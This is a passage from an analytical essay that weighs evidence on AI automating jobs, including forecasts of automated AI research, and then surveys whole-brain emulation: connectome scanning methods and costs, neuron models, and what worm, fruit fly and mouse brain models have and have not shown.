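Economists who look at the whole economy have found little effect from AI. The Yale Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had shown no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release. Of the 12 economy-wide indicators of AI transformation that the Stanford lab follows, seven showed no transformation as of May 2026. In an S&P Global survey, the share of companies that had cut staff because of AI in the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share that had added staff. The balance in its previous report was neutral or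 slightly positive. The survey counts companies rather than jobs, so it doesn't measure how many people lost work.

### Cars and robots

None of these tests includes physical work, which is a large part of most economies. Driverless cars are the most advanced example of AI doing such work. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week in American cities. In the company's own analyses, they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities.

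But Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and in December 2025 the company issued a software recall to correct this. Google began the project in 2009. After 17 years, the service is safer than human drivers on ordinary trips but still mishandles some situations that most drivers would find easy.

A general-purpose robot has to handle objects that nobody planned for, whereas a car has one job and its designers know its shape, its controls and the rules of the road. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina, in about 1,250 hours of work. The robots repeated one task at one station, for fewer hours than a full-time employee works in a year. Another company, 1X, had just started taking orders for a household robot,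 and planned to have people guide it remotely through chores it couldn't do alone. Neither company's robot came close to being able to replace a plumber, though robots have probably improved since then.

Emulations would face some of the same limits. An emulation of a plumber would know how to fix a pipe, but it would still need a robot body with good enough hands.

### Whether jobs could go suddenly

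Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly end most jobs. After a model improves, developers still have to build products that work reliably in a particular business, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. These steps can go only as fast as people and institutions adapt, however fast models improve. Similarly, factories gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and the work around many small motors.

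Waymo's record fits Narayanan's argument well. Office software may fit it less well, because a firm doesn't have to rebuild its workplace for an agent that can read the same files and answer the same emails as an employee. If a model could do the whole job, including learning how a particular firm works, a company could adopt it about as easily as it hires someone. The argument is strongest while models can do only parts of jobs, because firms then have to reorganise the work to benefit.

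People who expect faster change reply that AI may soon speed up its own development. The main evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, which had unusual access to the company's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

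A smaller experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It randomly assigned participants one of two models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure, so the gain could be much smaller for deciding what to research.

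A doubling of speed need not lead to another. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which produces more research, which in turn produces better AI. Progress keeps accelerating only if each trip round the loop produces a bigger gain than the last. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did, but is much less sure that runaway progress would follow, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments.

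Narayanan's later steps would remain even if AI research progressed very fast. But there would be fewer things that models can't do, and firms would have less time to adjust. AI companies could plausibly automate most of their own research years before hospitals and building sites change much.

### Current forecasts

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated researcher, but notes that people still choose the priorities and judge the results. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that its research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. Naam, looking at OpenAI's and Google's data, thinks such extrapolations are badly wrong.

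Forecasts for work in general are later and vary much more, from the 2030s for AGI to 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since full automation includes jobs such as plumbing and AGI may not. The rest depends largely on how quickly models improve at work that nobody can score automatically, and Matt Putz of METR expects this improvement to remain hard to measure.

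## What must be copied from a brain, and how it would be done

Researchers have tried, on small animals or tiny pieces of tissue, most of the steps needed to copy a brain, but nobody has completed the full sequence on any brain. Mapping the wiring of a human brain now looks like a problem of scale and money. Turning that map into a working copy of a person depends on facts about neurons that nobody has established yet.

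### Preserving and cutting the tissue

As the animal dies, technicians pump chemicals through its brain to preserve the tissue's structure. They then remove the brain and cut it into pieces small enough for the equipment to handle and for stains to soak through. Zanichelli and colleagues report that pieces 1 mm thick give reliable results but are harder to cut smoothly from bigger brains.

The images must be sharp enough to follow the thinnest axons, which are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Researchers therefore want each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, to be 10 to 20 nanometres across. Even at 20 nanometres, an image of a whole human brain would contain 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels, about a third of the number of square millimetres on the Earth's surface.

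### Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy

Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes, which easily resolve details this small. In one common method, technicians cut the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, image each section and stack the images in a computer. If the sections are 30 nanometres thick, an axon 1 mm long runs through about 33,000 of them, and a few lost or torn sections can make the axon hard to trace. The images are also in shades of grey and show little about which molecules a synapse contains.

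An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets round this by enlarging the tissue. Technicians soak it in chemicals that form a gel, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, and then add water so that the gel swells and stretches the tissue. After a 16-fold expansion, two points that were 16 nanometres apart are about 250 nanometres apart, and the microscope can separate them. Fluorescent antibodies can mark chosen proteins in the same sample.

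LICONN, a 2025 method that expands tissue before imaging it, resolves details of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. Its developers used a standard laboratory microscope to trace neurons in small samples of mouse brain, about as accurately as with the best electron microscopy. But tissue can swell unevenly, which distorts the map, and nobody has tried the method on anything close to the size of a human brain.

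Electron microscopy has the better record so far, but expansion microscopy looks more promising for a human brain. Its microscopes are much cheaper, and it can identify molecules, which the scan would have to do anyway.

### How many microscopes a human brain would need

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the volume of a human brain at about 1,200,000 mm³, which is 2,400 times that of a mouse brain. LICONN's developers imaged 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours. If one microscope ran at that rate for all 8,760 hours of a year:

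- volume imaged in a year: 0.001 × 8,760 / 6.5 ≈ 1.35 mm³
- time for a human brain: 1,200,000 / 1.35 ≈ 890,000 years

So the job would take 890,000 microscopes one year, or 89,000 microscopes ten years. The table compares this with other speeds.

| Method | Volume per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| LICONN, as measured | 1.35 mm³ | 890,000 |
| Electron microscope with 91 beams | 6.3 mm³ | 190,000 |
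| LICONN with optics 10 times as fast | 13.5 mm³ | 89,000 |
| LICONN with optics 56 times as fast | 75 mm³ | 16,000 |

The electron microscope in the table records 200 million voxels a second, each 10 nanometres across. This is the fastest rate in the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give for round-the-clock operation. They also cite an estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years, which implies a slower rate within that range.

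Some light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, already record voxels about 56 times as fast as LICONN did, but not yet sharply enough to trace every neuron. The table's estimate of 16,000 microscope-years assumes that engineers can combine that speed with LICONN's resolution. Each extra round of staining and imaging would add to the total.

At the electron microscope's rate, 20 machines would take about four years to scan a mouse brain. This is a projection, as nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution. The largest pieces of mouse and human cortex that researchers have imaged in this detail are each about 1 mm³.

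Electron microscopes for this work cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each. Scanning a human brain in ten years would take about 19,000 of them, which would cost between $10 billion and $190 billion. The images would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, roughly a seventh of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Compression would probably make storage less of an obstacle, since it has already shrunk such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace.

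### Tracing neurons and correcting the errors

Software first lines up neighbouring images, because a small misalignment can make it lose track of a thin branch. Neural networks then identify which voxels belong to the same cell. They sometimes split one neuron into pieces or merge several into one, and people have to find and correct these errors, which is called proofreading.

The Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate of the cost of mapping a mouse brain includes $7–21 billion for proofreading, far more than for taking the images. Wellcome estimates that proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with today's technology. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops brain-mapping tools, says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost. Its breakdown, which includes $800 million for aligning and tracing the images, supports that figure only if proofreading costs the full $21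 billion; at $7 billion, the share is about 86%.

These costs are falling quickly. In 2025 Google introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that checks whether a proposed neuron has a plausible shape. On high-quality images, it let people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time. If it did as well across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost about $80–250 million, roughly the same as taking the images. Schons writes in his Asimov Press essay that he now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, although later in the essay he puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions.

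A whole human brain would take far more work to check. Reviewers of the cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full time for a year. Even an 84-fold improvement would leave a year's work for 1.8 million people, so software would have to do nearly all of the checking.

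E11 Bio is trying to make the tracing easier. It uses viruses to carry genes into neurons, so that each neuron makes its own combination of proteins. This combination acts as a barcode that lets software match two pieces of the same neuron even if the tissue between them is missing. With 25 proteins, each present or absent, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible barcodes. Roughly 2,400 neurons in a human brain would share each barcode, but most would be far enough apart for the software to distinguish them.

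Getting the genes into the neurons is harder. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells. Neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person would also need the treatment before death.

The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, and proofreading alone costs up to about $1,000 for each. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To map one for about $1 billion, researchers would have to bring the cost down to about one cent per neuron.

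### What a wiring map leaves open

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but the strength of each connection also matters. Suppose a neuron fires when its inputs add up to at least 10, and two other neurons send it signals. Together, the two signals make it fire if the synapses have strengths of 6 and 5, but not if the strengths are 5 and 4, even though the wiring is the same.

In 2021 Holler and colleagues combined electrical measurements of synapses in slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength. If this holds across the human brain, a scan could provide a reasonable estimate of each synapse's strength.

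But a synapse's effect also depends on its molecules, which determine whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron and how its response changes during a burst of signals. LICONN's developers stained proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, as well as gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopes often miss. They then trained a network to predict the positions of some proteins from the shape of the tissue alone, which could save rounds of staining. Nobody knows how many kinds of molecule a scan must identify, and Schons warns that it could be hundreds.

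The best way to set the remaining numbers would be to record every neuron at work before the scan. The largest recordings in a mouse cover about a million neurons, or around 1% of its brain. In a person, a single probe can record only about a hundred at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a complete human brain will never be possible. Researchers would instead have to study small animals, whose neurons they can both record and map, to learn how to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure and molecules. They would then apply the same method to a human scan. Nobody has shown that this works even within one species.

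### Neuron models

The simplest widely used model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the cell as a single point with a voltage u, which input current I pushes up and which otherwise drifts back to a resting value u₀:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R · I

Here R is the cell's electrical resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When the voltage u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and u resets.

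The 1952 Hodgkin–Huxley model tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium ions through the cell's outer membrane, so it reproduces the shape of each electrical pulse. More detailed versions divide the neuron into compartments, because a branch can process signals before they reach the cell body. Some models have thousands of compartments, although two to five may be enough for many purposes.

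Researchers fit these models to recordings from real neurons, often using gradient descent, the method developers also use to train AI. But quite different settings can produce the same recorded behaviour, so a good fit alone doesn't make a model an emulation.

### Adding plasticity

Synapses change over periods ranging from milliseconds to weeks. When a neuron fires several times in quick succession, its synapses may weaken because their supply of transmitter runs low, and they recover within seconds. Simple equations describe this weakening and recovery well.

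Lasting changes are harder to model. Under a common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. In its basic form the rule can't account for the effects of rapid bursts, so researchers have extended it to include longer patterns of firing or the amount of calcium in the cell. Neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones over days and weeks.

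A scan can't supply these rules, because it records the brain at one moment and destroys it. Researchers would have to learn them from other tissue, and they still have no reliable way to follow a living neuron's shape as it changes.

An em whose synapses couldn't change lastingly couldn't learn a new job, but it could probably answer a question, because ongoing activity and brief changes in its synapses can hold information for a short time. Language models can work with fixed weights because they have access to their whole input at every step. An em could take notes, but it would have to keep rereading them and would never become skilled at anything new.

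Hanson compares an imperfect brain emulation to a worker on moderate doses of drugs. The comparison is more convincing for moment-to-moment behaviour than for learning. Some sedatives leave people able to hold a conversation but impair their ability to remember it later.

### Connecting a body

Brains deprived of sensory input stop working normally, so an em would need a real or simulated body. Engineers already have fast physics software for simulating a body, but it is still unclear how closely it must resemble the original body.

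People who want an em's body to match the original closely point out that a person's movements are tuned to the length and weight of their limbs, and that hormones and other chemicals from the body constantly affect mood and drive. But people who lose a limb or get an artificial ear keep their memories and personality. A generic body would probably do for an em that works at a desk, if the em could adapt to it and the model included some substitute for the body's hormones. An em of a surgeon might have to relearn how to use its hands, which it could do only if its plasticity worked.

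### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the possible levels of detail as a ladder. The main levels that include individual neurons are, roughly:

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| Spiking network | Connections, the state of each synapse and when each neuron fires |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages and currents in each part of a neuron |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules |
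| Proteome | Amounts of each protein and the activity of genes |
| Protein complexes | The state and position of groups of proteins |
| Single molecules | The movements of individual molecules |

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) describes the right level of detail for an emulation as the one where adding detail no longer makes the model more faithful, but removing it would lose functions that matter. Most participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop expected this level to be around detailed electrophysiology. Sandberg thinks emulation is unlikely ever to be feasible if it has to model the brain down to proteins, because that would take too much computing.

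Hanson is among those who expect a fairly high-level model to be enough, and he thinks an emulation can ignore most of a cell's chemistry. The best evidence for this view is a model of the fruit fly brain that used very simple neurons and still predicted the results of many experiments on feeding and grooming.

Schons thinks any workable emulation will need hormones and similar signals, as well as some cells that aren't neurons. The brain's other cells include glia, which support neurons and may also influence their signals. Neurons release hundreds of kinds of neuropeptides, small proteins that can spread beyond the synapse and act for seconds to hours. In worms, signals often take routes that the wiring map doesn't predict, partly because of chemicals like these.

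These findings are compatible if different behaviours need different levels of detail. A fly extends its mouthparts within a fraction of a second of tasting sugar, which leaves little time for slow chemistry to matter. A lawyer's concentration over an afternoon, or her memory of a case a month later, probably depends much more on that chemistry. I therefore expect simple models to produce convincing short demonstrations well before they can do a job usefully.

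Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting as much data as possible on the wiring, activity and molecules of a few small animals, then finding out by experiment which details a model needs to match each animal's behaviour.

### When a human emulation might arrive

People sometimes quote a 50% chance of human emulation by 2064. The figure comes from Sandberg's 2014 model, and it applies only if emulation ever arrives. The model generated 100,000 possible futures, and in each one emulation arrived when the last of its requirements did:

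arrival date = the latest of (computing, scanning, neuroscience)

Sandberg assumed that serious work on scanning would begin within 30 years and then take about a decade, and he used a much wider range for neuroscience. He drew the computing budget from a range of $1 million to $1 billion and did not include a budget for scanning. He describes the inputs as his own guesses.

Among the futures in which emulation arrived, half had it before 2064, a quarter before 2053 and only 2.4% before 2040. In 20% of all futures, computing never became cheap enough, and including these lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%. An earlier version, which used different data on computing prices, gave a median arrival date of 2059, but 51% of its futures failed, so the chance of emulation by that date was about 25%. The failures follow from an assumption that the price of computing eventually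 stops falling, and Sandberg warns against treating them as a serious estimate of whether emulation is possible.

Schons's forecast of a human emulation by the late 2040s depends on first succeeding with a much smaller brain, which he expects within three to eight years with about $100 million in funding. His cost estimate of tens of billions of dollars assumes that prices will fall a long way, since he calculates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices. He doubts that AI will greatly speed up the physical work.

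In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle, described human emulation as "likely a few decades away" and gave the same three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish. These estimates add little independent support, because they appear in an article about the report led by Schons, which Anton Arkhipov, a researcher at the institute, co-wrote.

The official schedule for mapping a mouse brain is slower than Schons's. A US National Institutes of Health programme launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. If the full map has to wait for that infrastructure, researchers would have only a few years to turn it into the working mouse emulation that Schons expects in the 2030s.

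Schons forecasts an emulation of a generic human brain because he expects researchers to combine data from many people to fill the gaps in each person's data. A team copying a particular lawyer would have to get her connections and synapse strengths from her brain alone.

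## What computer models of worm, fly and mouse brains have shown

Small animals provide the best evidence on how much a wiring map can reproduce, because researchers can check models of their brains against the living animals. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models from 0 to 3 on each of ten features. No model scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every model. Even so, one of the simplest models has made correct predictions that biologists did not expect.

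### The worm's 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long, and the usual laboratory form has 302 neurons. Researchers published its wiring in 1986 and have since completed about ten more maps, covering both sexes and several stages of development. Nobody has emulated the worm, even though it has so few neurons and the first map is decades old.

Worm wiring maps, like others, don't show everything a model needs, so modellers often have to guess details such as whether a connection excites or inhibits. There are more than a million ways (2²⁰) to label just 20 connections as exciting or inhibiting, and a worm has thousands. Most worm neurons respond by degrees instead of firing all-or-nothing pulses, so a modeller also needs to know how each neuron turns its inputs into an output. Researchers have measured this for only some of them.

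Recordings of neural activity only partly fill these gaps because they cover only about half of the worm's neurons at once. According to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, a model of the whole worm would need several kinds of experiment on the same animal, as well as data from many animals. Zanichelli and colleagues found that data on both the wiring and activity of the same individual are extremely rare in any species.

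By 2018 the open-source project OpenWorm had joined a model of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* to a model of its body moving through fluid or gel. *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024) describes a more detailed model, BAAIWorm. It includes 136 neurons involved in sensing and movement, each with a realistic shape and ion channels.

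Even with the measured wiring, this network didn't behave like a worm's. The developers then had a computer adjust the strengths and signs of the connections to make the network's activity realistic. When they connected the network to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment, the body zigzagged towards a target much as a real worm does.

BAAIWorm shows that a network with a worm's wiring can steer a simulated worm's body. Its fitted connection strengths may not match those in a real worm, since other sets might work as well. The model also includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, well below the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a "whole brain" model.

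### A very simple model of the fly brain

The fruit fly has a much larger brain but a better record. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting the first version, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

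Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier release of this map into a working model by adding very little else. They treated every neuron as the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit, silent until something stimulates it. When one neuron fires, the input it gives to another is

input = ±0.275 mV × number of synapses between them,

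with a plus sign if the first neuron excites and a minus sign if it inhibits. Software had already predicted which transmitter each neuron uses, and the team took the sign from that. The 0.275 millivolts was the only number they tuned. Everything else came from the map or from earlier work on flies.

The team tested the fly brain model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs. So the result depended on which of the fly's connections were strong and which were weak, not just on the overall mix.

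Some of the model's predictions were new. One group of taste neurons, which biologists had thought attracted flies to low concentrations of salt, suppressed feeding in the model except when the sugar was strong. Experiments on living flies confirmed both effects. The model also predicted that one group of touch neurons would barely activate a neuron that triggers antennal grooming, although the wiring diagram shows 78 synapses directly from the group onto that neuron. Recordings from flies confirmed this.

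The model failed on a cell type that probably works by releasing another neuron from inhibition, because inhibiting an already silent neuron does nothing in the model. It also failed on Usnea, a cell type that is very important for feeding. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene needed to make neuropeptides, in Usnea cells only, the flies behaved as if those cells had been silenced. Neuropeptides are slow chemical signals, so such signals seem to matter even in a quick reflex.

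The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes another model built from the fly's neural wiring. The model identified ten types of neuron likely to coordinate grooming. When researchers activated one inhibitory type in living flies, the flies stopped grooming almost at once, as the model had predicted.

### What the 91% figure measures

Articles about brain emulation often say that a model of the fly brain is 91% accurate. The figure comes from Shiu and colleagues, who tested 164 of their model's predictions in experiments and found that 91% were consistent with the results. The predictions were about individual neurons in the feeding and grooming circuits, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether silencing it makes a fly less likely to extend its proboscis.

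Most of the 164 came from one experiment, in which the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%, because only 14 types lift the proboscis. The model identified 10 of those 14, with one false alarm, which is a fairer measure of its accuracy. It was right on 84% of the other 58 predictions. These results are impressive for such a simple model, but they cover only two well-studied circuits, not the rest of what a fly does.

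The figure's meaning has changed as people have repeated it. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives 91% as the "behavior accuracy" of a virtual fly that the company Eon Systems showed in 2026, but Shiu and colleagues had published the number two years earlier. An announcement quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* instead gives 95% as the accuracy with which the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour. That number probably comes from the experiment in the table.

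### Eon Systems' embodied fly

Shiu now works at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. In March 2026 it released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating, with its brain activity animated alongside. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team built its virtual fly from parts other researchers had already published. The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model, with a separate model of the visual system attached. The body is NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly.

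The system repeats a short cycle. If the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, software activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The software then reads a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain towards the body. It converts their activity into instructions for the body's controllers, such as "turn" or "groom". The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

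A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon used only a handful and set by hand how strongly each affected the body. The controllers could already make the body walk because their developers had trained them to imitate fly movements. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, control movement. Eon's post describes the activity in the visual system as "somewhat decorative" because it had little influence on the simulated fly's behavior.

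According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a short script could replace the simulated brain and produce much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. This is a sound objection to the video as evidence, but it doesn't weaken the earlier results on feeding and grooming, which Shiu and colleagues checked neuron by neuron in living flies.

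Andregg has replied that uploading comes in degrees. By that standard, any model that uses some real wiring is a partial upload, including the 2024 brain model. Shiu told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### The male map and the video games

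In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, which maps a male fly's brain together with the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacked. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes this as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The map lets researchers compare the sexes and begin to see how much wiring varies between individuals, which anyone copying a particular brain would need to know.

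Within days, people were posting videos of the male fly's connectome playing *Doom* and *Minecraft*, controlling a robot, and slicing blocks in time to music in the virtual-reality game *Beat Saber*. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose source code he could find. In most of them, signals did not run all the way from the senses through the connectome to movement. The *Beat Saber* system's builder said it was overtrained on one song and failed on others, so it can't have been relying much on what the fly saw. Other builders trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or used backpropagation to change the strengths of its connections. Mineault thinks the connectome is irrelevant in those cases, because the training can produce the behavior whatever the wiring.

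Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into movement is still a research problem. He still likes the videos as a way to interest people in neuroscience.

He also suggests that flies may be an unusually easy case because their brains are very similar from one fly to the next, and the wiring determines much of what they do. Learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. A model can therefore get a fly's sugar reflex right by copying wiring that nearly all flies share, whereas most of what makes a lawyer employable is in connections she acquired through years of training. The fly results are good evidence that simple neuron models can reproduce inborn reflexes, but they provide little evidence about whether a scan could recover what an animal has learned.

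### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered Eon's announcement with a deliberately absurd experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, she and her team used an artificial neural network to connect a model of the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a virtual fly body. The artificial network turned the fly's sensations into inputs for the worm brain and the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The team kept the worm brain fixed and trained the artificial network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for imitating a walking fly.

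The result walks convincingly on six legs, although the worm's brain evolved in an animal with none. Brunton's team argue that the artificial network did all the learning, and that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well in place of the worm brain.

The team didn't test this, as reviewers of the paper pointed out. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side, so the worm circuit might have supplied a useful rhythm that the artificial network converted into steps. To rule that out, the team would have to repeat the experiment with a random network and with a shuffled worm connectome. One reviewer also asked whether the team could have discovered from the results that the brain was the wrong one if they hadn't known it from the start.

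Even without those controls, the sphinx shows that a system with the wrong brain can produce lifelike movement, so a video of a walking fly is very weak evidence that the model behind it works as a fly's brain does. Eon's fly isn't an exact parallel. The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts, while Eon's own post describes links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. But in both systems, a trained component outside the connectome controlled the walking. Shiu and colleagues' feeding result is stronger evidence because the behaviour disappeared when they shuffled the wiring.

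### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

No one has mapped a whole mouse brain, so modellers start from maps of small pieces. To make the largest of these maps, the MICrONS project recorded neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched films, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The map covers 0.2% of the brain and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. A model of this block also can't work by itself as a piece of brain, because many of the axons in it come from cells outside the block.

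MICrONS is valuable mainly because it recorded both the wiring and the activity of neurons in the same animal. Its researchers compared the two and found that neurons are more likely to connect if they respond to similar features of an image. Rules like this could eventually help modellers infer what a neuron does from its connections, which they would have to do for a human brain.

Unlike the fly model, the models that best predict the activity of mouse neurons are built from recordings of activity and leave out the wiring. One example is the network that Wang, Fahey and colleagues trained on recordings from eight mice. It was tested on how well it predicted activity in the visual cortex of a mouse looking at a screen, and the test did not cover the animal's decisions or movements.

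Neuroscientists call such a network a "digital twin". In November 2026 The Transmitter covered a Stanford University project to build one of the human brain. A model fitted to recordings of a person's brain can learn only what the recordings capture, which is little, so it isn't an emulation, though the name may suggest one. It could be useful in medicine, for example to predict how a patient's brain will respond to a stimulus. But it couldn't do the patient's job, and it wouldn't contain the synapses that hold the patient's memories.

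### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne to model mammalian cortex in detail. Ten years later his team published a model of about 0.3 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

Nobody had traced those connections. The team measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of a sample of neurons, filled the volume with digital copies, and decided which cells should connect using rules about where their branches come close to each other. The finished model reproduced several experimental results it had not been fitted to, so the method captured some of how cortex works. But the wiring was typical of rat cortex rather than copied from a particular rat, so the model couldn't have held any rat's memories.

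In 2009 Markram said a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years, and in 2013 the European Union began the Human Brain Project, which he led at first. It lasted ten years and cost about €600 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management. The project then changed its leadership and moved towards shared data and computing tools. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a research platform called EBRAINS, and models of individual patients' brains that surgeons have tried using to guide epilepsy operations.

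Blue Brain failed by the standard of Markram's forecast, which is a good reason to be wary of confident dates for emulation. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* calls it a failed project, but that is too harsh a verdict on the science. Both projects produced data and software that other laboratories use, and neither tested whether scanning a particular brain and running the result would work. Blue Brain did show that extensive biological detail can't make up for missing measurements of the wiring. The fly model later achieved a lot with accurate wiring and very little biological detail.

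### What would count as a convincing test

Researchers have not agreed on how to test an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference, as well as prediction of neural activity. Eon says it is drafting its own framework for grading how faithful an emulation is.

A team should at least fix its model before the test and then try it in situations that weren't used to build it. It should also run the same test on the alternatives that critics have proposed: a shuffled connectome, a random network of the same size, and a simple script. If any of these scores as well as the model, the test provides no evidence about the copied brain. Eon could have added such controls with very little effort.

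Interfering with neurons tests a model more strictly than comparing its normal behaviour with the animal's. If researchers silence a neuron in an animal and the same neuron in the model, both should go wrong in the same way. There is no reason to expect this of a model that produces the right behaviour by a different mechanism. Shiu and colleagues ran this kind of test on a few neurons and one reflex at a time. An emulation would have to pass it across the animal's whole range of behaviour, with errors no larger than the variation between trials in the living animal.

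None of this would show that the model is a copy of one individual, which the economic case for ems depends on. To test this, researchers could teach one animal something that others of its species don't know, such as to avoid a harmless coloured light, and then scan it. Its emulation should avoid the light, and an emulation of an untrained animal should not. The trained animal's emulation should then learn something new and still remember it days later. No team has reported such a result for any species.

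The larval zebrafish may be the best animal for testing whether a model built from an animal's brain can predict how that animal responds. It is transparent, its brain is small enough to map completely, and researchers can already record about 80% of the brain at once, though too slowly to catch every spike. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released a preliminary dataset of brain activity and wiring from the same fish. Because the scan destroys the brain, the team would have to record the fish's responses to every test beforehand and withhold them from the people who build the model.

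## What an hour of machine work would cost on each route

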